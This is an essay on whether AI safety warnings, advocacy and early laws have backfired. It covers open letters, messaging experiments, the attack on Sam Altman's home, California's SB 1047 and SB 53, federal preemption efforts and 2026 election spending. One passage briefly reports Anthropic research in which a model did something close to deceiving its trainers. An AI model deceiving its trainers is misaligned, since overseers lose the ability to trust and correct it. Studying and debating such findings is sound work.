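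The critic's best point is that Ngo seems to compare real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes, when the fair comparison is with whatever would have taken their place. A group trying to stop an oil refinery on a wetland has to choose its allies before it knows how many it will need. If it accepts people who simply like the view, they may turn against the group when someone proposes a solar farm, but if it refuses them, it may lose the wetland. The critic thinks that without the AI safety community, which goes back to about 2004, cheerful futurists who never noticed the danger would have taken its place.

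Ngo accepted much of this. He agreed that the idea could demoralise people, since those who do nothing can accuse those who tried and failed of pessimizing, and he said it should not carry enough weight to directly determine what anyone does. He expects other institutions, such as law firms, to betray their stated values too, but thinks people take activists more at face value. He hopes to describe the mechanisms formally, and says that if he can't, it should count against the concept.

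A warning that led someone to found a dangerous company did the same harm whether we call that a curse or bad luck. The distinction matters for what to expect of the next warning. If movements systematically tend to defeat themselves, people should be suspicious of any campaign before they know its details, but if each failure has its own causes, they have to judge campaigns one at a time. Ngo's examples can't settle this, because a list of movements that backfired doesn't show how many didn't. The critic is also baffled that the list includes liberalism, which dominated half the world for half a century.

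Segerie gives a third explanation in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He partly agrees with Ngo that raising awareness can contribute to AI races and the creation of new labs, but he thinks this happens mainly when advocates have no concrete proposals. He suggests pairing warnings with specific demands, and says advocates now have many, such as enforcing the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

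This explanation fits 2014 fairly well. Bostrom described an enormous problem but gave his readers no obvious task, and two of the wealthier ones came up with their own. It fits Yudkowsky less well, because he specifically asked for research on how to make superintelligent machines safe. A founder could easily believe that his lab was doing that research. So the demand has to be one that people can't claim to meet by building AI.

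### What four public statements asked for

Since 2023, researchers and public figures have made several joint appeals, with quite different demands. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Musk, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI.

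No leading lab paused. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Musk announced xAI within four months of signing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter's demands were too weak, and he explained why in the article that persuaded Sherman.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The signatories did not call for any specific action. About a week later the British prime minister announced a summit on AI safety, and in November 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there that the most capable models could cause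 catastrophic harm. The prime minister had met the heads of three labs the week before the statement was published, so the statement deserves only part of the credit.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, of October 2025, made the largest demand: a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again. The other signatories included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading labs did not sign, and no government has adopted such a ban.

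Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026. Its title refers to speed, whereas the earlier letters' titles referred to a pause or a ban. At about the same time, henryaj observed that the leaders of basically every frontier lab were calling for an international agreement to slow or pause development. The latest was Hassabis, who had suggested an American regulator to vet models that companies chose to submit. Henryaj called this "much too little, much too late". After three months, it is too early to tell whether the letter will move anyone further.

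The pause letter does not appear to have discredited the cause, since the heads of three leading labs signed a statement about extinction ten weeks later. Alarm also does not appear to have made the subject partisan by 2025, when Bannon and Rice signed the same document. Neither fact is proof, because the organisers chose whom to approach, and the statement with the most impressive list of executives required nothing of them. According to Segerie, 40 members of Congress have now publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023, though improvements in AI may have contributed more to this than the letters did.

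Some reactions have also been hostile. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed communication about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money." It also quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington regards them as the devil. But these complaints are more about money and a closed circle of insiders than about the content of the four statements, and they resemble the reactions Ngo expects when a movement seems to be seeking power.

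### What experiments have measured

Some researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as bias and misinformation, complained that the statements' talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm to society now, or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern throughout.

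That is good evidence against distraction among readers, but it doesn't show that the two concerns never compete for legislators' time or foundations' money. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, not after years of campaigning. Gilardi drew a modest conclusion in a University of Zurich release, saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Another worry is that extreme campaigners damage moderate ones. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement. Every participant read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of a more radical group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the radical group used tactics such as violence or destroying property.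 The moderate group looked less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more easily.

This result may not hold for AI safety campaigns, because neither experiment involved AI groups. The gain came from radical tactics, not a radical agenda, so it gives no reason to think that demanding a ban on superintelligence makes milder proposals more popular. The moderate group gained because participants could see that it was separate from the radical one. Newspaper readers who have never heard of any AI safety group may not make that distinction.

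Warnings may also fail to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they favoured talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a communications group whose earlier poll found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

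In light of these results, Segerie says that most advocacy so far may have achieved nothing. A warning that achieves nothing has wasted some money and effort, the same loss that cautious funders attribute to research, but it has not backfired. His figures for persuasion in general also suggest that single messages do little in either direction. In the best studies he knows of, a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifts people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. An open letter that most people see only as a headline is unlikely to do much more, which limits both the harm and the good it can do to public opinion of AI safety.

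### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Experiments that measure average opinion can't test whether alarm provokes extremism. If one reader in a million reacts to a warning with violence, a study with 10,800 participants will almost certainly include no such reader.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an exterior gate. Prosecutors say that a 20-year-old man from Texas had travelled there to kill him. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the man then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told people there he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place. Police found a jug of kerosene and a document in which he allegedly called for the killing of AI executives and investors,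 listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he had written about "our impending extinction".

He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. The US attorney said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change policy or coerce officials. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. The suspect has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov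 cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The suspect had a loose connection to AI safety. He had reportedly posted 34 messages under the name Butlerian Jihadist in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The name comes from the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He had also published essays on existential risk. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* notes that nobody knows what turned him from online argument to violence. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

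If the defence is right about the psychosis, the warnings did not cause the illness but may well have given it a target and a justification. Resentment of executives can do the same without any talk of superintelligence. Luigi Mangione became a folk hero online after the killing of the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Within two days of the firebombing, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over shots at Altman's house.

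A person who issues a warning can't choose who hears it, so the risk resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that it depends on the most extreme listener rather than the most optimistic judge. Suppose that one listener in a million would turn to violence. A warning that reaches 100,000 people then has about a 10% chance of provoking an attack, and one that reaches ten million is almost certain to. But climate scientists and campaigners have warned far more people than that of catastrophe, and Transformer notes that oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably made people violent. Either the rate is much lower than one in a million, or it depends on what frightened people can do instead.

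Transformer prefers the second explanation, and suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of "sounding the alarm before building a broadly-appealing coalition" that could turn anxiety and anger into political work. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, some with slogans only insiders would understand. After the attack, people with no connection to AI safety joked about it on Reddit and asked on Instagram how to contribute to the suspect's bail. The journalist Brian Merchant thinks they were responding to a story about unaccountable billionaires, and Transformer argues that safety groups left that anger for others to organise.

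The first half of this argument is hard to check, because we can't tell from one man's attack what a broader movement would have prevented. Few people would expect a coalition concerned with jobs and data centres to reach everyone in a psychotic crisis. The observation about the audience is better supported, because thousands of people who disliked AI companies had no interest in what the safety groups were saying.

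A broad coalition brings its own problems. The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that AI safety should try to become a popular movement. He fears that it would drop extinction for causes that attract crowds, and would use up its two assets, the credibility of its experts and a vague public preference for regulation. Messengers are also hard to control. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, because clips had surfaced in which he said it would be fitting for people to answer the AI race by going to the labs and setting fire to them. He said he regretted the words. An advocate who reaches ordinary people is valuable partly because he doesn't talk like an institution, but that also makes him more likely to say such things.

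Transformer's case is hard to use in support of the asymmetry argument because it concerns the order of two kinds of action. It implies that campaigners should have started organising ordinary people earlier. A group that spent those years on strategy research would have had no coalition either. Research could have helped only if it had been about how audiences respond, and Segerie says almost nobody studies that systematically.

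### The 2022 dispute over buying time

The safety community had argued about outreach before most of this happened. In 2022 members of the forum LessWrong debated a post called *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, which proposed that many people working on technical safety should try to delay dangerous AI instead, largely by persuading others of the risk. Segerie associates the verdict with a debate between John Wentworth and Thomas Larsen, and summarizes it as a belief that outreach backfires when people do it poorly, and that people would do it poorly. Katja Grace, who runs a research project on the future of AI, argued the same year that the community was averse to slowing AI and had not properly examined that aversion.

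The verdict is a small-scale version of the asymmetry argument, and it depends on a forecast about competence. The sceptics of 2022 in effect judged that the chance of doing outreach well was less than the break-even point, about 55% in the earlier worked example, though most of them had never tried it. Segerie now disagrees with them but thinks they were probably reasonable given the evidence they had.

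Opinion has since shifted toward public advocacy and governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which spent most of its history on technical research, now prioritizes public communication and AI governance. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience in 2025. Soares spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's office, and in February 2026 the two men met Senator Bernie Sanders. Safety leaders surveyed that month at a summit on existential security ranked advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities.

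This doesn't show that the sceptics were wrong in 2022. Nobody has since shown that outreach usually goes well, and Segerie's own evidence is two years of meetings that he attended as the head of an advocacy think tank. It is clearer that one possible harm has shrunk. In 2014 a rich man could learn from a warning that superintelligence was worth building, but by 2026 investors had already heard this from the companies. The danger of recruiting builders, which was the best reason for keeping quiet, had mostly passed. The remaining dangers, a partisan reputation and an occasional violent listener, grow with publicity, and waiting would not obviously reduce them.

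Others would leave the persuading to events, because they expect a frightening accident to convince people faster than any campaign. Segerie cites a reply from Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, that an event changes people's minds only if it fits what they already believe would prove danger, they can recognise it quickly, and it suggests an obvious next step. Many safety researchers had said they would want to shut AI down if they caught a model deceiving its trainers. When Anthropic published research in which a model did something close to that, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted.

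Segerie saw the same thing happen in 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was alarmingly good at hacking. It helped him interest ministers' advisers in cyberattacks, but they went no further, and several asked whether it was just hype. They distrusted the warning because it came from the company selling the product. The people who were worried about AI had made their own warnings less believable by founding labs.

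## Has early AI legislation done lasting damage?

A bad law ought to be easier to undo than a company or a public alarm, because legislatures regularly amend and repeal laws. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is less sure, and told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the world people wanted to avoid.

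### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball debated the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, published by Shapira. Ball objected that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence. He imagined a system that has solved the major open problems in mathematics, speeds up science, and is a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He expects such a system by about 2030, thinks it could be harmless, and fears that the definition would outlaw it. He also argued that the ban would need an exception for people studying whether such systems can be safe, since they would have to build at least parts of one, and that whoever got the exception would have a monopoly.

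Ball's example of lock-in is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. It relies on trials that measure a drug's average effect across many patients. He thinks this worked when doctors thought cancer was one disease, but that patients now need much more personalized treatments. The system is hard to change because many people depend on it, including those who run the trials. Ball still wants companies to test drugs. He worries that legislators would write today's assumptions about AI into law in the same way, and that most of those assumptions will turn out to be wrong.

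He also doubts that the government could do the job well. He said he wouldn't worry much about the result if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he worries about the agency that politicians would create, with union representatives on its panels and a remit that included job losses. In an essay summarised by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he sits on the board, he predicts that public employees and threatened professions would distort any regulation of AI models. He told Tegmark that a system of prior approval might leave the world less safe as well as less inventive.

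Ball would prefer to let developers gain experience, courts handle the first harms through lawsuits, and engineers agree on technical standards before lawmakers write those standards into law. In another essay, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute also summarises, he calls starting with regulation "backwards". But he does not oppose every rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed rules for large AI developers rather than for particular models or uses. Ball also conceded to Tegmark that lawsuits are inadequate when a disaster costs more than the responsible company could pay.

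Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars but would not work for hydrogen bombs, and that superintelligence is like the bombs in this respect. He thinks a law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make a biological weapon, and require companies to convince independent experts that their systems won't cause those harms.

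One of his examples was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had maimed more than 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States, because an FDA reviewer held up its approval. The correct history supports his argument better, since prior approval worked. It also complicates Ball's argument, because waiting for harm doesn't guarantee a more flexible law. Congress began requiring controlled trials to show that drugs work in 1962, in reaction to thalidomide, and Ball considers that rule outdated.

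### Is the disagreement only about the odds?

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie says he leans heavily towards Tegmark and attributes the dispute mainly to the probability of catastrophe. When Shapira asked for that probability, Ball said it was below 1%, perhaps 0.01%, and Tegmark said it was above 90% if AI companies remained free to release superintelligence without approval. If a licensing law reduced the risk by a tenth, the reduction would be 9 percentage points using Tegmark's lower bound and a thousandth of a point using Ball's 0.01%. A reduction of 9 points would justify a great deal of clumsy regulation.

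Segerie's answer works well against the complaint that early laws are too costly, but less well against the claim that they might make AI more dangerous. If the same law raised the risk by a tenth, someone who agreed with Tegmark would have to count that as a loss of 9 percentage points. A high probability of catastrophe raises the stakes of both good and bad laws, so it remains uncertain whether early laws raise or lower the risk.

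Ball's worst case is that a small group controls the most powerful AI and rules without real democratic consent. He thinks licensing could make this substantially more likely. Segerie wants research into whether a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. So even people who expect a catastrophe have reason to check whether early laws go wrong and whether anyone can fix them. It matters whether legislators can change the text and whether the enemies, alliances and drafting habits a law creates outlast it.

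### California's vetoed bill and its successor

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down completely, hire outside auditors from 2026, and take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

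OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Californian members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. They said that it would push AI development out of the state, that it dealt with speculative dangers, and that such matters belonged to Congress. The strongest objection concerned open models. A company that publishes a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies or control what they do with them. Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball* reports Ball's view that the liability and safety-plan rules could make open development harder, particularly for developers with less money.

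Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener used their report in drafting SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, to report serious incidents to the state, and to protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care.

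Anton Leicht had feared that the veto might lead politicians elsewhere to conclude that the case for a safety law was weak, since even California couldn't enact a fairly minimal one. Green-Lowe replied that opposition appears whenever someone introduces a serious bill, so delay would only postpone the opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and he thought it absurd to hope that none would notice such a bill.

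Later events fit Green-Lowe's view better. The same senator got a second bill, SB 53, past the same governor within a year, and some opponents of the first bill accepted it. Soon after the veto, Ball said on a Lawfare podcast that openness about safety plans, one of the first bill's ideas, was "a good idea in general for the industry". According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he came to support SB 53, which is mostly about openness. SB 1047 may also have helped SB 53 by making it look mild in comparison.

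The failure of SB 1047 still delayed California's rules on safety plans by a year and left the state with a weaker law. The dispute also hardened people's positions. One of the podcast's hosts, the law professor Kevin Frazier, said that the bill had become a "litmus test". Perhaps a modest transparency bill would have passed in 2024 without the quarrel, but nobody knew that transparency was the part both sides could accept until they had fought over the larger bill.

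### Biden's order and the Republicans

President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among many other things, it required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order itself was about as easy to reverse as government action can be, since revoking it took only the president's signature.

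The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could devise something better, which it never did. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same number, as did a Utah bill and a federal bill of 2026. A stopgap from 2023 has outlived the order that created it and a change of president, which is a small but real example of what Ball fears. The damage looks slight so far, and SB 53 adds a test based on a company's revenue. But developers can now make a model more capable without a larger training run, for example by giving it more time to reason, so the number is becoming a worse guide to danger.

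Some people also blame the order for turning Republicans against AI safety. In the comments on Green-Lowe's post on advocacy, one reader argued that safety advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats. The reader thought that the administration created lasting Republican opposition to something fairly neutral just by putting some of those proposals into effect. Another reader said that Republicans oppose whatever Biden supported, but only weakly, and noted that some in Congress were backing protection for AI whistleblowers that week. Green-Lowe tended to agree with the second reader. Even in 2025, the Republican staffers he had met weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the new administration's position.

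Green-Lowe still considered the executive order careless. He advises advocates to insist that any bill they endorse has sponsors from both parties, which an executive order can't have. He thought that going around legislators predictably backfires, and that the order offered too little in return, since a company could report alarming test results and then release the model anyway. The reader who had described lasting Republican opposition answered that having to report bad results is a strong incentive to avoid them, and added that executive action appeals to people who think time is short and don't expect Congress to act. Anyone who believes there is little time left to act therefore gives up a lot by following Green-Lowe's rule, because it rules out whatever only one party is willing to do now.

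Later events don't support the claim of lasting, general Republican opposition. The Trump administration renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute but kept it, and Ball told Tegmark that its purpose was to produce technical standards. Segerie notes that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to test their most advanced systems for loss of control before release, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

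In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

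The Utah case suggests that Biden's order explains little of the White House's hostility. The administration opposed a Republican's bill in a Republican state, so it evidently objected to state regulation itself and not just to policies associated with Democrats. Following Green-Lowe's rule wouldn't have saved that bill. Support from both parties may be necessary for a lasting law, but it doesn't protect a law from a president who dislikes the policy.

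### Europe and Colorado postpone

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and, short of bans, put the heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement. It had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one before the act became law in 2024.

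The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider has to document its models, publish a summary of the data it trained them on, and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models also have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules.

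The older part of the EU AI Act, its duties for high-risk systems, has been postponed. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others.

The delay gives some support to Ball's preferred order of events. It happened partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which is what he predicts when legislators write the law first. It is less clear that this did lasting damage. Legislators postponed the duties before they applied, so the main effects of the premature dates were that companies wasted some preparation and the public lost some protection. The law still sorts uses by risk, and that scheme will be much harder to change than a date,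 but it did not prevent legislators from adding rules for general-purpose models when they turned out to need them.

Segerie worries instead about enforcement, and thinks it entirely plausible that companies will face no meaningful penalties even when they plainly break the act, as he says has happened under the EU's law on online platforms. By a count he cites, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. An early law that nobody enforces doesn't lock companies into much, though it may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

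Colorado undid most of its early AI law within two years. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in 2024, with reservations, to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators later postponed it, and Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department challenged it in court. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains, the state rewrote the law before any judge had ruled, and in May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The reversal is evidence against lock-in, but it was a poor result for people who wanted the protections.

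### The attempt to override the states

The strongest evidence for lasting political damage is the campaign in Washington to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language.

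The administration also acted without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a light national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on the theory that existing federal rules already override laws like Colorado's.

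None of these steps was a statute, and the proposals in Congress kept getting narrower. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. The full text of her version had not appeared by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

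It is hard to say how much of this campaign was a reaction to laws about catastrophic risk. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 that became law. They covered deepfakes and biased decisions as well as rogue AI. Companies that objected to fifty different sets of rules would still have had many to object to without Wiener's SB 1047. But the safety bills did give opponents some prominent targets.

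Overriding state laws would also be an early, high-profile step based on a guess about the future, so the asymmetry argument applies to a freeze on regulation as much as to regulation. Ball has supported such a step himself. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he mentions a proposal he wrote with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein for Congress to reserve the regulation of AI models for the federal government. That might prevent fifty bad laws, but it could also prevent the state experiments that would show which laws are bad. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December debate in which Fiefia defended the states as laboratories and objected to a three-year pause, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

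### Money and the 2026 elections

Some of the industry's leaders founded Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single, light national standard, to influence who writes the laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* lists Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its donors. Another group, Public First, supports candidates who want more oversight, and Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that the group's Public First Action committee had raised. Two companies founded by safety-minded people, or their leaders, were therefore funding opposite sides of the fight over regulation.

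Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act as a state assembly member and was running for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. This is the clearest case of an early AI law hurting a politician's career, though one race isn't enough to establish that he lost because of the law.

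The results of the 3 November elections went more the other way. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, with two of those races still undecided. These win rates, 59% and 85%, are not directly comparable because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Its riskier bets mostly failed, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED. They included the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, one of the people behind Colorado's original law.

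Neither committee can claim much credit for the overall result, because both had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*. Democrats won across the country, and voters were angry about data centres. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so it is implausible that early laws and failed bills had turned the public against regulation.

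Leading the Future, an industry-funded committee, spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and Ron Conway, the committee's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Still, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the committee intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign. The safety bills probably hastened the creation of this permanent, well-funded opponent, which is a lasting political effect.

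### The laws that passed anyway

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order against state laws. Legislators amended it the following spring to bring it closer to California's SB 53, though developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, and California has enacted SB 813, which began in 2025 as a plan for private expert bodies to certify developers' safety. Ball also favours private governance, so at least some of this later legislation started from ideas close to his.

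Other states went ahead with broader laws. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

The failure of SB 1047 therefore didn't discourage other states for long. Its successor became a model for them, which is also a kind of lock-in. Copying that law has saved years of argument if publishing plans and reporting incidents are the right first steps, but it may make a modest law look sufficient if the world needs compulsory testing or licensing soon. The original FRONTIER Act would have strengthened the lock-in by barring states from adding duties in the areas it covers, while Trahan's revision would let them go further.

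Her bill is now a test of Green-Lowe's advice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. In January, Democrats will have a large majority in the House and 56 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 Senate votes, and Trump could veto any that pass. An override would take 67 Senate votes, including at least eleven Republicans. Proceeding without Obernolte might still produce a House bill that Democrats could take up again after the next presidential election, but it would risk making AI safety a Democratic cause.

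That risk is probably greater now than it was after Biden's order, because many Democrats have just won by campaigning against technology companies. There are some signs of resistance. In November more than two dozen representatives joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with a Republican among its three chairs, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature next session.

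## What has deliberation taught, and what has it cost?

The worked example about waiting simply assumed that research would be correct 70% of the time. If real research is no better than a coin toss at telling helpful steps from harmful ones, waiting gains nothing, however uncertain people are at the start. One of the fullest accounts of such research comes from a grantmaker that had to decide which AI work to fund.

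### Hundreds of hours, little agreement

Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI governance work, began making grants in the field in about 2015. Six years later, it still couldn't find enough good ones to spend money as fast as it wanted. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, gave several reasons in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021). One was that nobody knew which intermediate goals to support. These are goals, such as a particular policy, that should make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely if achieved.

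He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with the field's most experienced people, and they agreed on very few that they thought would do more good than harm. They didn't agree on whether slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, how such a catastrophe would most likely happen, or whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with existing methods. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, though this could be because more people had joined the discussion. His colleagues who worked on pandemics seemed to have an easier time.

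He was just as discouraging about research meant to settle these questions. He and others had tried it for several years, and he wasn't sure it had produced much. The work that had helped him most included forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive, measurements of how AI models improve with scale, and studies of the supply chain for computer chips. These are mostly facts about the world rather than judgments about policies. He explained that such judgments depend on many factors, only a few of which anyone had studied in depth.

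This is one person's impression, and a funder explaining why it hasn't spent more has some reason to stress how hard the choice is. If he was right, though, his account is good evidence for the asymmetry argument's claim that it was uncertain whether many actions would help or harm. But it is also evidence that years of paid thinking had done little to resolve that uncertainty, and the argument depends on deliberation resolving it.

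He suggested that people spend years building credibility and experience instead of stopping to think until the answer appeared. They could then be useful during a "crunch time" when the most important decisions would be made. If it came this century, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. In his view, people who wanted to do strategy research should usually work in a government or a leading AI lab first. He also expected some questions to become clearer as people watched events. His belief that people would learn a good deal by doing other things is closer to Green-Lowe's view of politics than one might expect from a funder of research.

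### Twelve tentative policies

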